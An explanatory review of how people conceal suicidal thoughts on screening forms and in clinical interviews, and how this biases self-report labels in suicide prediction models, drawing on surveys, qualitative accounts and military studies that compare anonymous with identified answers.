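# Hidden suicidal thoughts and the reliability of self-report labels in clinical prediction models

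## How answers about suicidal thoughts become training labels

Suicide prediction models are computer programs that use medical records or questionnaire answers to estimate how likely a person is to be thinking about suicide or to attempt it. Researchers have built many of them, and the systematic review *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* covers 104 studies. Many of these models learn from people's own answers to a question about suicidal ideation, which means thinking about killing oneself (active ideation) or wishing to be dead (passive ideation). When a model is trained to predict this answer, the answer is called a self-report label. However, some people who have suicidal thoughts say they have none.

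Suppose a woman who has thought about ending her life on several days in the past fortnight sees her doctor about headaches. The receptionist hands her a depression questionnaire, and its ninth question is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting herself. She ticks "not at all", and the clinic's software stores a 0. Two years later, a research team trains a model on the clinic's records. Her record is labeled negative, and nothing in the data distinguishes her from patients who gave the same answer truthfully. She is a hidden positive, a person who has the condition but is labeled as not having it.

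For her suicidal thoughts to be labelled 1 in the training data, she had to have them during the period the question covers, someone had to ask about them, she had to recognise them, recall them and choose to report them, someone had to record her answer, and a researcher had to code that record as a 1. She chose not to report them. This is concealment, which means knowingly denying or understating suicidal thoughts. Non-disclosure is broader and covers suicidal thoughts that go unreported for any reason, including that nobody asked. A denial is a recorded "no", whether true or false.

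### Where the answers come from

The woman's form was the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams tested on 6,000 patients (*The PHQ-9*, 2001). Patients rate nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Item 9 combines the wish to be dead and thoughts of hurting oneself in one question, so someone who self-harms without wanting to die can truthfully score above zero. Kroenke and colleagues reported 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity for major depression at a total score of 10 or more. These figures don't measure how well item 9 detects suicidal thoughts.

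The screening version of Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026) has six questions. Two are about wishing to be dead or not to wake up, and actually thinking about killing oneself, in the past month. People who report such thoughts then answer three more questions about how far their thinking has gone towards intention and a plan. Everyone answers the last question, which covers suicidal behaviour over their lifetime and in the past three months.

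Many hospitals use the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). NIMH's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool* lists four questions. Two ask whether, in the past few weeks, the patient has wished to be dead or felt that they or their family would be better off if the patient were dead. The other two ask about thoughts of killing themselves in the past week and whether they have ever attempted suicide. A "yes" to any of the four makes the screen positive and leads to a fifth question, about suicidal thoughts right now. Staff are to give every patient, whatever their answers, the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which people in the United States can call or text. According to *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, a single medical centre carried out 76,924 ASQ screens in a year.

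Clinical interviews have no fixed wording or time frame. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* reports that half of the closed questions in emergency department assessments either had a narrow time frame, such as tonight or tomorrow, or were explicitly linked to going home. Diagnosis codes are even further from the patient's words. A clinician or clerk picks them from the International Classification of Diseases to describe a visit, and the patient may never have answered a standardized question.

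These sources can disagree even when a person answers candidly. *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth* compared item 9 with the ASQ in young people with type 1 diabetes. Item 9 identified 60% of those who screened positive on the ASQ, and 91.7% when the ASQ's question about lifetime attempts was left out. Most of the people item 9 appeared to miss had attempted suicide in the past but had nothing to report from the last two weeks.

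### What goes missing between thought and label

Suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, so someone who had them yesterday may truthfully report none today. A label based on that answer is correct for today but can be wrong if a researcher uses it to represent a different period.

Staff often don't ask about suicidal thoughts, or don't record the answer. In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency department in the US Indian Health Service that was meant to screen every adult. Staff had documented an ASQ result at 26,896 of 42,915 visits (62.7%). In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) watched recordings of 319 psychiatric outpatient appointments in the UK and found that psychiatrists assessed suicidal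 ideation in 77. Some services also ask in stages. The trial protocol *Implementation of collaborative care for depression in VA HIV clinics* describes US veterans' clinics where staff give the Columbia scale only after a positive answer to item 9, so patients who falsely answer "no" to that item are not given the scale.

Retrospective answers can also miss suicidal thoughts that people reported at the time. In *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, Shin, Gratch and Cha (2025) sent adolescents brief phone surveys five times a day for two weeks, then asked the same four questions about the whole period. Of the 48 who had reported some suicidal ideation on the phone, 20 denied it on the closing survey and 17 in the closing interview. Those who denied it on the survey had reported ideation about 5 times on average, compared with about 21 for the others. Shin and colleagues think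 deliberate evasion is probably not the main cause, partly because stigma scores did not differ between the groups and partly because the adolescents rated their own closing answers as accurate. The second reason is weak, since someone hiding ideation might also rate their answers as accurate. But some of the 20 may have denied ideation without meaning to hide it. Any rating above the lowest on a seven-point scale counted as ideation, so they may have had only one or two faint moments and answered that they had none over the two weeks.

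People who have suicidal thoughts then decide whether to report them. Some conceal them for reasons they describe in their own accounts, but the person asking also influences the decision. McCabe and colleagues found that 62 of 83 questions about suicidal ideation invited a "no" (for example, "No thoughts of harming yourself?"). Patients said "yes" to 6 of those 62, and to 8 of the 21 questions that invited a "yes". The emergency department study found a wider gap for self-harm, which 8% of patients disclosed when the question invited "no" and 65% when it invited "yes". Neither study assigned the wording at random, and a clinician who senses danger may ask differently. McCabe and colleagues found no significant tendency to put the "yes" questions to the more suicidal patients, but with only 21 such questions, their check could easily have missed one.

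About a quarter of McCabe's patients told a story instead of answering "yes" or "no". One woman, in tears, told her psychiatrist that she would sometimes like it all to stop. When the psychiatrist asked again about suicidal thoughts, she said she didn't really know. The psychiatrist then asked whether she had ever done anything to harm herself, got a "no", and moved on to other symptoms. Her response is hard to label because, although she concealed nothing, her clearest answer was a denial of self-harm.

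An inconsistent record does not prove concealment. Ros, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, looked for patients at a Chicago children's hospital who had reported a suicide attempt on the ASQ and later answered "no" to the same question. The question covers the patient's whole lifetime, so one of the two answers must be wrong. They found 140 such cases. In 26 of them, the chart suggested that the original "yes" was the mistake, either because of a clerical error or because the young person had made plans but no attempt. Ros and colleagues class the rest as non-disclosure, but a chart cannot show whether a patient deliberately hid an attempt.

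More information is lost when staff record a patient's visit. *Children and Young People Presenting in a Pediatric Emergency Department* covers young people in north-west England who all came to hospital with suicidal ideation. Staff used the code for suicidal thoughts 10% of the time, and the code they used most was "social problems". Free text can recover some of what the codes miss. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, by Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, follows the work of a Dutch team that ran language software over clinicians' daily notes and found suicide incidents that nobody had reported.

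*Ecological Momentary Assessment and Machine Learning for Predicting Suicidal Ideation* and *Suicidal ideation among mental health patients at hospital discharge* both code a score of 0 on item 9 as "absent" and scores of 1 to 3 as "present". Researchers also have to decide how to handle blank and refused answers. Goklish and colleagues excluded visits without a documented screen from their main analysis and included them in a second one. NIMH's rules for refusals differ between young people and adults, so the same refusal can become a 1 in one dataset and a 0 in another.

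Small losses at each step can add up to a large loss of labels. Suppose that at each of the five steps after the thought itself (asking, recall, reporting, recording and coding), 90% of the people with suicidal thoughts who reached that step get through it. Then 0.9⁵, or 59%, end up with a label of 1. The disclosure rate, *c*, is the share who report their thoughts in a given setting, which here is 0.9³, or 73%. Concealment accounts for only one of the three factors in *c*, the one for reporting.

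### The same answer as an input and as a label

In supervised learning, a developer assembles a table of past cases, each with inputs (such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier answers) and a label of 1 or 0. In the simplest kind of model, the program gives each input a weight, adds up a score for each case, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the scores and the labels. The developer then applies the final weights to people whose labels are not yet known. Training checks the scores only against the labels, so if a label records whether someone ticked a box reporting suicidal thoughts, the model learns to predict who ticks that box, which can differ from who has the thoughts.

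In that table, answers about suicidal thoughts can be either inputs or labels. Goklish and colleagues used them as inputs, along with diagnoses, medication and earlier visits, to predict a suicide attempt or death within 90 days. Of the 55 patients who later attempted suicide or died, 41 had no positive ASQ at an emergency visit in the 90 days before. A false "no" gives the model less information about a patient's risk, but the label still records what happened afterwards, so the model can be trained to treat a "no" as weak reassurance and rely more on other inputs. The ASQ alone flagged 18% of the visits that were followed by an attempt or death. The model flagged 78% of them, at a threshold that also flagged about a quarter of all visits. Goklish and colleagues caution that this is not a head-to-head comparison, because the model also used earlier screens.

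Inputs can be biased when staff question some patients more than others. The Dutch team saw this risk in their suicide questionnaires because a missing score partly reflects who was asked.

When the woman's answer is used as a training label, nothing contradicts a false "no." Training lowers the predicted risk for her and for anyone who resembles her. How much damage this does depends on how many people hide their suicidal thoughts and who they are.

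In some studies, both the predictors and the label come from self-report. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Which PHQ-9 Items Can Effectively Screen for Suicide?*, used the PHQ-9 answers of 8,760 college students to predict the result of a standard psychiatric interview's suicidality module. A student who hid suicidal thoughts on both would have reassuring answers and a label of 0, so a model's prediction of 0 would count as correct.

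### Measuring accuracy

Researchers evaluate a test or model by comparing its results with a reference standard, the measurement treated as the truth. In *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, experts read the charts of 600 children's emergency visits and decided which visits involved suicidal ideation. The table compares their decisions with whether each visit had a suicide-related diagnosis code.

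| | Code present | No code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts found suicidal ideation | 105 | 39 | 144 |
| Experts found none | 98 | 358 | 456 |
| Total | 203 | 397 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the test flags, here 105 of 144 (73%). Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag, here 358 of 456 (79%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, here 105 of 203 (52%).

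That last figure is low compared with the one in *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, where chart review confirmed 96% of coded suicidal ideation. The two figures probably measure different things. The children's study used the same 203 flagged visits as the test for ideation, preparatory acts and attempts, so a code for any suicide-related event counted as a flag for ideation.

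Positive predictive value also falls as the condition gets rarer. Ideation was present at 24% of the visits in the table. If it were present at only 3%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct. Suicide attempts are rarer than ideation. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* reports that the top score on item 9 had a specificity of 99.6% for adolescents' attempts and a positive predictive value of 4.8%.

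Most models produce a score, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly picked positive case scores higher than a randomly picked negative case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Kroenke and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.95 for the PHQ-9 and major depression. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the people it gives a 10% risk turn out to be positive. Halving every predicted risk in such a model would make the risks too low but leave the AUC unchanged, because the order stays the same.

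All of these figures depend on a reference standard that can miss hidden suicidal thoughts. A child who told nobody about suicidal thoughts would have no record of them in the chart, and would be one of the 358 in the table. The ASQ's validation has the same weakness. *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* reports a sensitivity of 96.9%, but the reference standard was the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire, another form that the young patients filled in themselves. This means that 96.9% of the patients who showed elevated risk on the questionnaire also said "yes" on the ASQ. A patient who hid suicidal thoughts on both counted as a true negative.

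## Why people hide suicidal thoughts, in their own accounts

Some people who hide suicidal thoughts from a clinician later tell a researcher why. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, collected short written answers from 66 psychotherapy clients who had concealed suicidal ideation from their therapist. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy. The main one was involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even if they mentioned only mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment also mattered, but less.

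Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, had already analysed 107 clients, who appear to include those 66. The clients answered an open-ended online survey question about what made it hard to be honest about their suicidal thoughts, and 56 (52%) mentioned hospitalisation. Twelve feared new or different medication, nine didn't want other people to find out, seven wanted to protect people they loved, and four worried about their career or education. Nine did not want anyone to be able to intervene, so concealment isn't limited to people with mild thoughts. Others hid their thoughts because they were sure they would never act on them.

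### Consequences and shame

In some other surveys, embarrassment is the most common reason. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 4,510 US adults in two online samples, one of them limited to people aged 50 and over. Respondents reported whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, 38% in the first sample and 37% in the older one had avoided telling a clinician about them. People then ticked their reasons on a list. Embarrassment was the most common (73% and 71%), followed in the first sample by not wanting a lecture or judgement (66%, and 53% in the older sample), not wanting a difficult next step such as medication or therapy (62% and 51%), and not wanting the information in their medical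 record (57% and 53%).

These percentages pool all four subjects, so we can't tell from them why people hid suicidal thoughts in particular. Blanchard's data suggest that the pooling matters a lot, because shame seems to be about equally common whatever the secret is, while fear of consequences is about five times as common when the secret is suicidal thoughts. Of 60 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist, 62% ticked embarrassment or shame and 73% ticked practical consequences. Among 612 who had been dishonest about something other than suicide, the figures were 61% and 14%.

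The format of the question also affects which reasons people give. Only 16% of Blanchard's 107 clients mentioned embarrassment or shame in their own words, far fewer than ticked it on a list. The list may have reminded people of a feeling they hadn't thought to mention, or shame may be easier to admit by ticking a box. The share citing practical consequences was 73% in both formats.

Fear of hospitalisation may not be the main reason for concealment everywhere. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries, all with a history of suicidal thoughts, "Have you ever denied or concealed thinking about suicide from a doctor or clinician?" They sorted the reasons people gave for doing so, and the largest category (35.6%) was "negative internal experiences", which sounds closer to shame than to fear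 of hospitalisation.

People gave all of these answers to researchers, and someone guarded with clinicians may be guarded with researchers too. Roske (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, looked instead at what people post unprompted, using 98 of the most viewed TikTok videos found in searches about lying to a therapist or doctor. Ninety gave a reason. In 31, the creator presented disclosure as bringing punishment, and in 17 of the videos the creator expressed a wish to avoid the hospital. Managing other people's feelings and impressions came up in 28, for example not wanting to upset a therapist or disappoint a parent. Painful feelings, or not knowing what one felt, came up in 21, and a low opinion of treatment in 17. Shame did not emerge as a theme, and Roske suggests that people who feel a lot of it may be unlikely to post.

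The videos cover psychiatric symptoms in general, and the search terms and popularity ranking determined which were included. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common each motive is among patients. Still, the fear of hospitalisation came up again without a researcher asking about it, which makes it less likely to be a product of the surveys. One creator also filmed how a false label is produced, moving their pencil back and forth between the lowest and highest answers on a symptom questionnaire before denying every symptom.

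### Weighing the risks against the help

Blanchard and Farber describe their clients as making risk-benefit calculations. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of research on general practice, similarly reports that patients balance stigma, judgement and hospitalisation against the chance of getting support. On this view, someone reports suicidal thoughts when

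*qB > pL*,

where *q* is the chance, as they see it, that speaking up brings help, *B* is what that help would be worth to them, *p* is the chance that it brings something they dread, and *L* is how bad that would be. Suppose a man sees a 50% chance of help worth 10 to him and a 30% chance of a hospital stay that would cost him 50. The expected benefit of speaking up is 5 and the expected cost is 15, so he says nothing. If he learned that the chance of a hospital stay was really 5%, the expected cost would fall to 2.5 and he would do better to speak.

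People may overestimate *p*. Blanchard and Farber suspect that many clients have exaggerated ideas of what disclosure leads to. *Effect of informed consent on veteran disclosure of suicidality and risk factors*, a thesis on US veterans, argues that the consequences veterans fear are relatively unlikely and that standard consent procedures may leave patients unsure of this. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, point out that psychologists in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom have no legal duty to tell others about suicidal thoughts unless telling someone is the only way to avert an immediate and specific risk of harm.

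But some people fear the hospital because they have already been there. Several of Blanchard's clients described earlier admissions as traumatic, and in nine of the TikTok videos, people described being hospitalized after answering honestly. For these people *L* is large, and better information about *p* may not change their minds. Medical bills can make *L* larger. In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues spoke to a patient who was still paying off the bills for involuntary stays and the ambulance rides that came with them.

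Worries about work can be well founded too. Litschi, Lancaster and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 clinicians at a US network of mental health clinics for service members, veterans and their families for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*. The clinicians thought that clients kept quiet about suicidal thoughts mainly because they feared hospitalisation, loss of independence and the judgement of other service members. Some noticed more reluctance among older soldiers. Active-duty clients referred by the military's health plan have to sign a release that lets the clinic communicate with the military facility that made the referral, so they have reason to doubt that their conversations are private.

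For young people, the person who might find out is often a parent. McGillivray and colleagues surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who, in the past year, had both had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Of the 490 who answered whether they had told the professional about the thoughts, 191 (39%) said they had not. The most common reason, which 133 of the 191 (about 70%) gave, was concern that the professional wouldn't keep it confidential. The paper reports 26% because it divides by the whole sample.

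People may also expect little benefit from telling someone. In the same survey, 81 people said that suicidal thoughts interfered with their lives less than other problems did, 80 expected the thoughts to go away, and 65 didn't think a professional could do anything about them. McGillivray and colleagues call this last belief false, since there are therapies that treat suicidal thoughts. But people's experiences of telling someone seem to be mixed. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) asked 812 people who had told someone about their suicidal thoughts how helpful it had been. On average, they rated most of the people and services they had told as neither helpful nor harmful.

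### Denials without concealment

Richards and colleagues interviewed patients who had denied thoughts of self-harm on item 9 of the PHQ-9 and then attempted suicide within 60 days. The team found 42 such adults in the records of a health system in Washington State, and 26 agreed to talk, most of them within two months of the attempt. Many said they had had no suicidal thoughts when they filled in the form, so if their accounts are right, some of the denials were true. Several described attempts they had not planned, often after heavy drinking.

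Others had suicidal thoughts in that period but didn't see themselves as denying them. One patient had been having such thoughts, but not while in the doctor's office, and answered for that moment even though item 9 covers two weeks. Another said that he never spent days feeling suicidal beforehand, and that he would have said "yes" if asked whether he felt emotionally overwhelmed. One found emotional subjects so hard to talk about that they avoided talking altogether, which doesn't seem much like weighing pros and cons.

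Other patients knowingly hid their suicidal thoughts. One was embarrassed and hated the idea of a record that made them look crazy. Another didn't know whether the therapist would call his wife. One woman wanted her clinicians to feel they were helping her, even when they weren't. Another expected her clinicians to blame her feelings on her drinking and do nothing.

Richards and colleagues don't say how many patients belonged to each group, so we can't tell from their interviews what share of denials before an attempt are concealment. The patients were also interviewed after a suicide attempt about an answer they had ticked on a routine form weeks earlier, so some may have reconstructed their reasons rather than remembered them.

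People also commonly keep quiet about suicidal thoughts without denying them. In the Australian survey, 61 of the young people said they hadn't told their mental health professional because the professional had never asked. Some of them also gave other reasons, so they might have hidden the thoughts even if asked.

### Who stays silent

The surveys suggest that some people with suicidal thoughts are more likely to report them than others, which would make the people with a label of 1 an unrepresentative sample of everyone who should have one. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues, 2018) used a health survey of 14,322 adults in the north-west of the Netherlands. Of the 719 who had seriously thought about ending their lives in the past year, 348 (48%) had not discussed it with anyone.

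People who had suicidal thoughts more often were more likely to have told someone. Each step up a four-point frequency scale, from "a few times" to "very often", multiplied the odds of having told nobody (the number who told nobody divided by the number who told someone) by 0.48. If half of the people who had the thoughts "a few times" had told nobody, about 32% of otherwise similar people one step up would have told nobody, and about 19% two steps up. People in severe distress and people in poor health were also more likely to have told someone, while people with few social contacts were less likely to. Men and women did not differ.

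The Australian figures show a similar pattern in disclosure to clinicians. Of the 230 young people who had attempted suicide, 176 (77%) had told their mental health professional about their suicidal thoughts, compared with 123 of the 260 (47%) who had never made an attempt. This is uneven under-reporting, in which the disclosure rate varies with people's characteristics, *x*, and is usually written *c*(*x*). If labels were based on what these young people told their professionals, those with a past attempt would be over-represented among the people labelled as having suicidal thoughts. The attempt itself may have caused some of the difference, because a professional who knows about an attempt is likely to ask about suicidal thoughts.

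In Rodriguez and colleagues' data on 1,074 US adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts, those with a past attempt again had about twice the odds of having told someone. Disclosure differed more by race, with Black participants having 0.28 times the odds of White participants, and Hispanic participants 0.66 times, after adjustment for income, education, use of mental health care and other factors. Training data based on such disclosures would include a smaller share of the Black and Hispanic people who have suicidal thoughts than of the White people who do.

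Findings on other characteristics are inconsistent. Women and younger people were more likely to withhold something in both of Levy and colleagues' samples, but that result again combines suicidal thoughts with depression, abuse and sexual assault. Rodriguez and colleagues found no clear difference by age or sex. The pattern for severity was the opposite in Spears, Shin and Cha's *Characterizing Silence* (2025), an anonymous survey of 154 US adolescents who had had suicidal thoughts. The 43 who had told no family members or peers tended to have more frequent thoughts than the rest.

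The studies' different comparison groups may partly explain the difference in results. Spears and colleagues left out 30 adolescents who had told everyone in their lives, so they compared those who had told nobody with those who had told only some people. The Dutch study compared people who had told nobody with people who had told at least one person. Both results may also be right. Frequent thoughts make help more valuable but also make a drastic reaction more likely, so a Dutch adult and an American teenager can reach different decisions about telling someone. The adolescents rated wanting to cope alone and fear of negative reactions as their strongest reasons for staying silent, with averages of 2.6 and 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

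These findings are not enough to identify which people are hiding suicidal thoughts. The model from Rodriguez and colleagues explained 16% of the variation in whether people had told someone, and the Dutch model had an AUC of 0.73.

Disclosure also seems to vary between countries. In the survey by Peterkin and colleagues, the share who had ever concealed suicidal thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. I would not read the Taiwanese figure as a sign of unusual openness, since people who have never discussed their mental health with a clinician have had little chance to conceal anything.

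Every figure here comes from people who admitted to a researcher that they had suicidal thoughts. Anyone who hid them from the Dutch survey too would be among the 95% who reported none, or among the 298 people who were left out of the analysis because they declined to answer the question. The survey sent each person a log-on code and told them it would link their answers to official data such as income, so some people may well have held back. If 200 people hid suicidal thoughts from both the survey and everyone they knew, the share who had told nobody would be 60% (548 of 919) instead of 48%. The accounts of motives have the same gap, because the people who most fear exposure are probably the least willing to explain that fear to a stranger.

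### What might help people to be honest

Blanchard asked 64 of the therapy clients how their therapist could make them more comfortable being honest about suicidal thoughts. Half of them (32, which the thesis prints as 45%) wanted assurance about what the therapist would do with the information. Twenty of these wanted a promise that the therapist wouldn't report it, eight wanted to know in advance what would lead to a report, and four wanted a say in the decision. Ten clients wanted their therapist to ask them directly, and thirteen said nothing would help.

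The most common request is the hardest to meet, because a therapist can't honestly promise never to act. Therapists can more realistically explain in advance when they would and wouldn't involve other people, which might be enough for clients who overestimate how likely that is. This would help less for clients whose thoughts are severe enough that the explanation confirms their fear.

The young Australians' answers were similar. Of the 513, 66% said they would be more likely to tell a professional if they knew what they said would stay confidential, 54% if the professional asked, 53% if they thought suicidal thoughts could be treated, and 52% if they expected not to be judged. The patients in Washington State wanted clinicians to listen and show that they cared without overreacting. In Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, the psychologist Joseph Obegi says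 "the problem is us", meaning clinicians, if people report suicidal thoughts on paper and then deny them in conversation.

To encourage disclosure, the clinicians Litschi and colleagues interviewed tell their military clients that suicidal thoughts are common and safe to discuss, explain what will and won't happen if a client reports them, and work with the client to plan safety measures at home. They also deliberately use standard questionnaires, because some clients answer one question differently from another. Several had clients who denied suicidal thoughts at intake but brought them up a few sessions later, once they felt safe. This suggests that labels from a first appointment will miss people who would disclose by the fifth. The study did not measure whether any of these approaches increased disclosure.

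A randomised trial in US primary care supports using a computer program to address men's own reasons for not talking about suicide. Middle-aged men with suicidal thoughts used the program shortly before seeing their doctor, while a control group watched a general video. Afterwards, 15 of the 21 men who had used the program said they had discussed suicide with the doctor, compared with 8 of 27 in the control group. *Primary Care Interventions in Male Mental Health and Suicide Prevention*, a systematic review, rates the trial as high quality, but the trial was very small. The researchers screened nearly 4,100 men to enrol those 48, all of whom had already told the research team about their suicidal thoughts. The program may not help a man who denies having such thoughts on the screening form, because he would never get to use it.

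## Anonymous and identified answers compared

To estimate how many people hide suicidal thoughts, researchers have asked the same people about such thoughts twice, once on a form that can be traced to them and once on an anonymous form. The estimate is meant to include people whom surveys about concealment miss.

An answer is anonymous if nobody, including the researchers, can connect it to the person who gave it. It is confidential if the researchers know or could look up whose it is but promise not to tell anyone else. It is identified if it goes under the person's name to someone who may act on it, such as a clinician. When the same people answer the same question on an anonymous form and an identified form on about the same day, their thoughts will have changed little between the two. If more of them report suicidal thoughts on the anonymous form, the likely reason is that nobody can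 trace their answers. However, few studies hold everything else constant, and an identified answer can also have consequences that an anonymous one can't.

### Four military studies

Much of the evidence comes from soldiers. US troops returning from a deployment must complete a Post-Deployment Health Assessment. *Response bias, weighting adjustments, and design effects in the Army Study* (Kessler, Heeringa and colleagues, 2013) points out that this form is neither anonymous nor confidential, because a health care provider reviews the answers with each soldier.

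According to PsychiatryOnline's *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* (2011), Colonel Christopher Warner and colleagues asked 2,500 members of a brigade about to leave Iraq to fill out an anonymous survey in addition to the routine form, and 1,712 did. Both forms used the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. On the anonymous survey, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 1.2% on the routine form. The share who met the criteria for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was 12.1% on the anonymous survey and 4.2% on the routine form.

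Vannoy and colleagues (2017) compared three measures of suicidal ideation at two army posts. The US Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC) summarizes the results in *Underreporting of Suicidal Ideation among U.S. Army Personnel* (2018). On an anonymous survey, 5.1% of soldiers reported suicidal ideation, compared with 3.0% on a research questionnaire linked to their health assessment and 0.9% in the assessment's spoken interview with a clinician (the summary misprints this last figure as .09%). The linked questionnaire and the interview were both traceable, but their rates differed by 2.1 points, half of the 4.2-point gap between the anonymous survey and the interview. Having to tell a clinician aloud may therefore matter as much as being traceable.

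The study concludes that screening identifies only one in seven soldiers with suicidal ideation, but 0.9 divided by 5.1 is 18%, or about one in six. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even 0.85 divided by 5.15 is about one in six. The one-in-seven figure must come from another calculation, perhaps one limited to soldiers who completed all three measures, but SPRC repeats it without showing how it was derived.

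*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality On Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (Anestis and Green, 2015) compared the answers that 789 members of the US National Guard gave to two measures of current suicidal thoughts. Participants knew that their answers to one measure could get them referred to on-site military mental health staff, who would not see their answers to the other. Suicidal thoughts were reported by 6.0% of participants on the measure that could lead to referral and by 9.4% on the other. The latter was confidential rather than anonymous, because Anestis and Green could match each person's two answers.

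Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, came closest to an experiment. They gave questionnaires to 611 UK military personnel in Iraq, and every other copy asked for the person's name, service number and address. They promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that the team would refer nobody for care, so the groups differed only in whether they had to identify themselves. Probable PTSD was more common in the anonymous group (4.8%, 15 people) than in the identifiable group (1.7%, 5 people). Symptoms of common mental disorders were also somewhat more common in the anonymous group (22.9% against 18.1%), but chance could explain that difference. The PTSD result suggests that having to give a name can reduce reporting even when the answers have no consequences, though it rests on only 20 cases. The questionnaire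 did not measure suicidal ideation.

### The disclosure rate these figures imply

Suppose a share π of the soldiers have suicidal thoughts. If a share *c* of those soldiers report them on the identified form and a share *a* on the anonymous one, the reported rates will be *c*π and *a*π. Their ratio, *c*/*a*, equals the disclosure rate *c* only if *a* is 1, meaning that everyone with suicidal thoughts reports them on the anonymous form.

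| Study | Traceable answer | More private answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannoy and colleagues, interview | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.18 |
| Warner and colleagues, routine form | 1.2% | 4.7% | 0.26 |
| Vannoy and colleagues, linked questionnaire | 3.0% | 5.1% | 0.59 |
| Anestis and Green, measure that could lead to referral | 6.0% | 9.4% | 0.64 |

The ratio was lowest when a clinician was certain to discuss the answer with the soldier, and higher for the two written measures less directly tied to a clinical conversation.

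These ratios compare totals, so they don't show how many people answered the two measures differently. Anestis and Green report that 61.5% of the people who disclosed suicidal thoughts on the more private measure denied them on the traceable one, which could lead to a referral, and that 39.0% of those who disclosed on the traceable measure denied them on the private one. Per 1,000 Guard members, about 36 disclosed on both measures, 58 only on the private one and 24 only on the traceable one. So although the ratio of the totals is 64%, only 38% of the people who disclosed privately (36 of 94) also disclosed on the traceable measure.

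Concealment is unlikely to explain the 24, because someone afraid of a referral would hardly report suicidal thoughts only where doing so could lead to one. These cases probably reflect differences between the two measures, or people who were unsure how to answer. If the same kind of inconsistency also produced 24 of the 58, fear of being traced would account for the other 34. The 38% figure therefore looks too low as an estimate of how many people disclose suicidal thoughts when they can be traced.

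### Other explanations for the gap

Differences in wording and timing are a problem for some of these studies. SPRC notes that the questions in Vannoy's study differed in both between measures. Anestis and Green always gave their two measures in the same order, so answering the first may have affected the second. Warner's study is stronger here because it used the same question on both forms.

The comparison's main weakness is that soldiers could decline the anonymous survey. If those with suicidal thoughts were more likely to take part, the 4.7% is too high. About 80 of the 1,712 participants reported suicidal ideation. If none of the 788 soldiers who declined had any, the share would be 80 of 2,500, or 3.2%, and *c* would rise from 0.26 to 0.38. Even under this extreme assumption, most of the gap between anonymous and identified answers would remain.

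Anonymous answers can also be careless or exaggerated. Fear and colleagues think exaggeration is unlikely because people gain nothing by it, but people can be careless without a motive, and when a condition is rare, a few mistaken ticks can greatly inflate the measured rate. If 2% of the soldiers without suicidal thoughts ticked "yes" by mistake on the anonymous survey and none did on the routine form, the true share with suicidal thoughts would be 2.8% and *c* would be 0.44. An error rate of about 3.5% would explain the whole gap.

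Some of Warner's results are consistent with careless answers on the anonymous form. Random ticking would add a similar number of percentage points to every rare answer. Concern about conflict with a spouse or relatives rose from 5.4% on the routine form to 8.6% on the anonymous one, and this 3.2-point gap is almost the same as the 3.5 points for suicidal thoughts. But soldiers may also want to hide family trouble from the army, and the gap for depression or PTSD was much larger, at 7.9 points.

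Some people also answer "yes" sincerely but mistakenly. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, Millner, Lee and Nock (2015) followed single questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour with more precise ones in an online survey of over 1,500 people. Nearly 9% of those who had said they had thought about suicide had meant something else, such as general thoughts about death. Such misunderstandings probably affect identified forms too, so they should distort the ratio less than careless ticks that occur on only one form.

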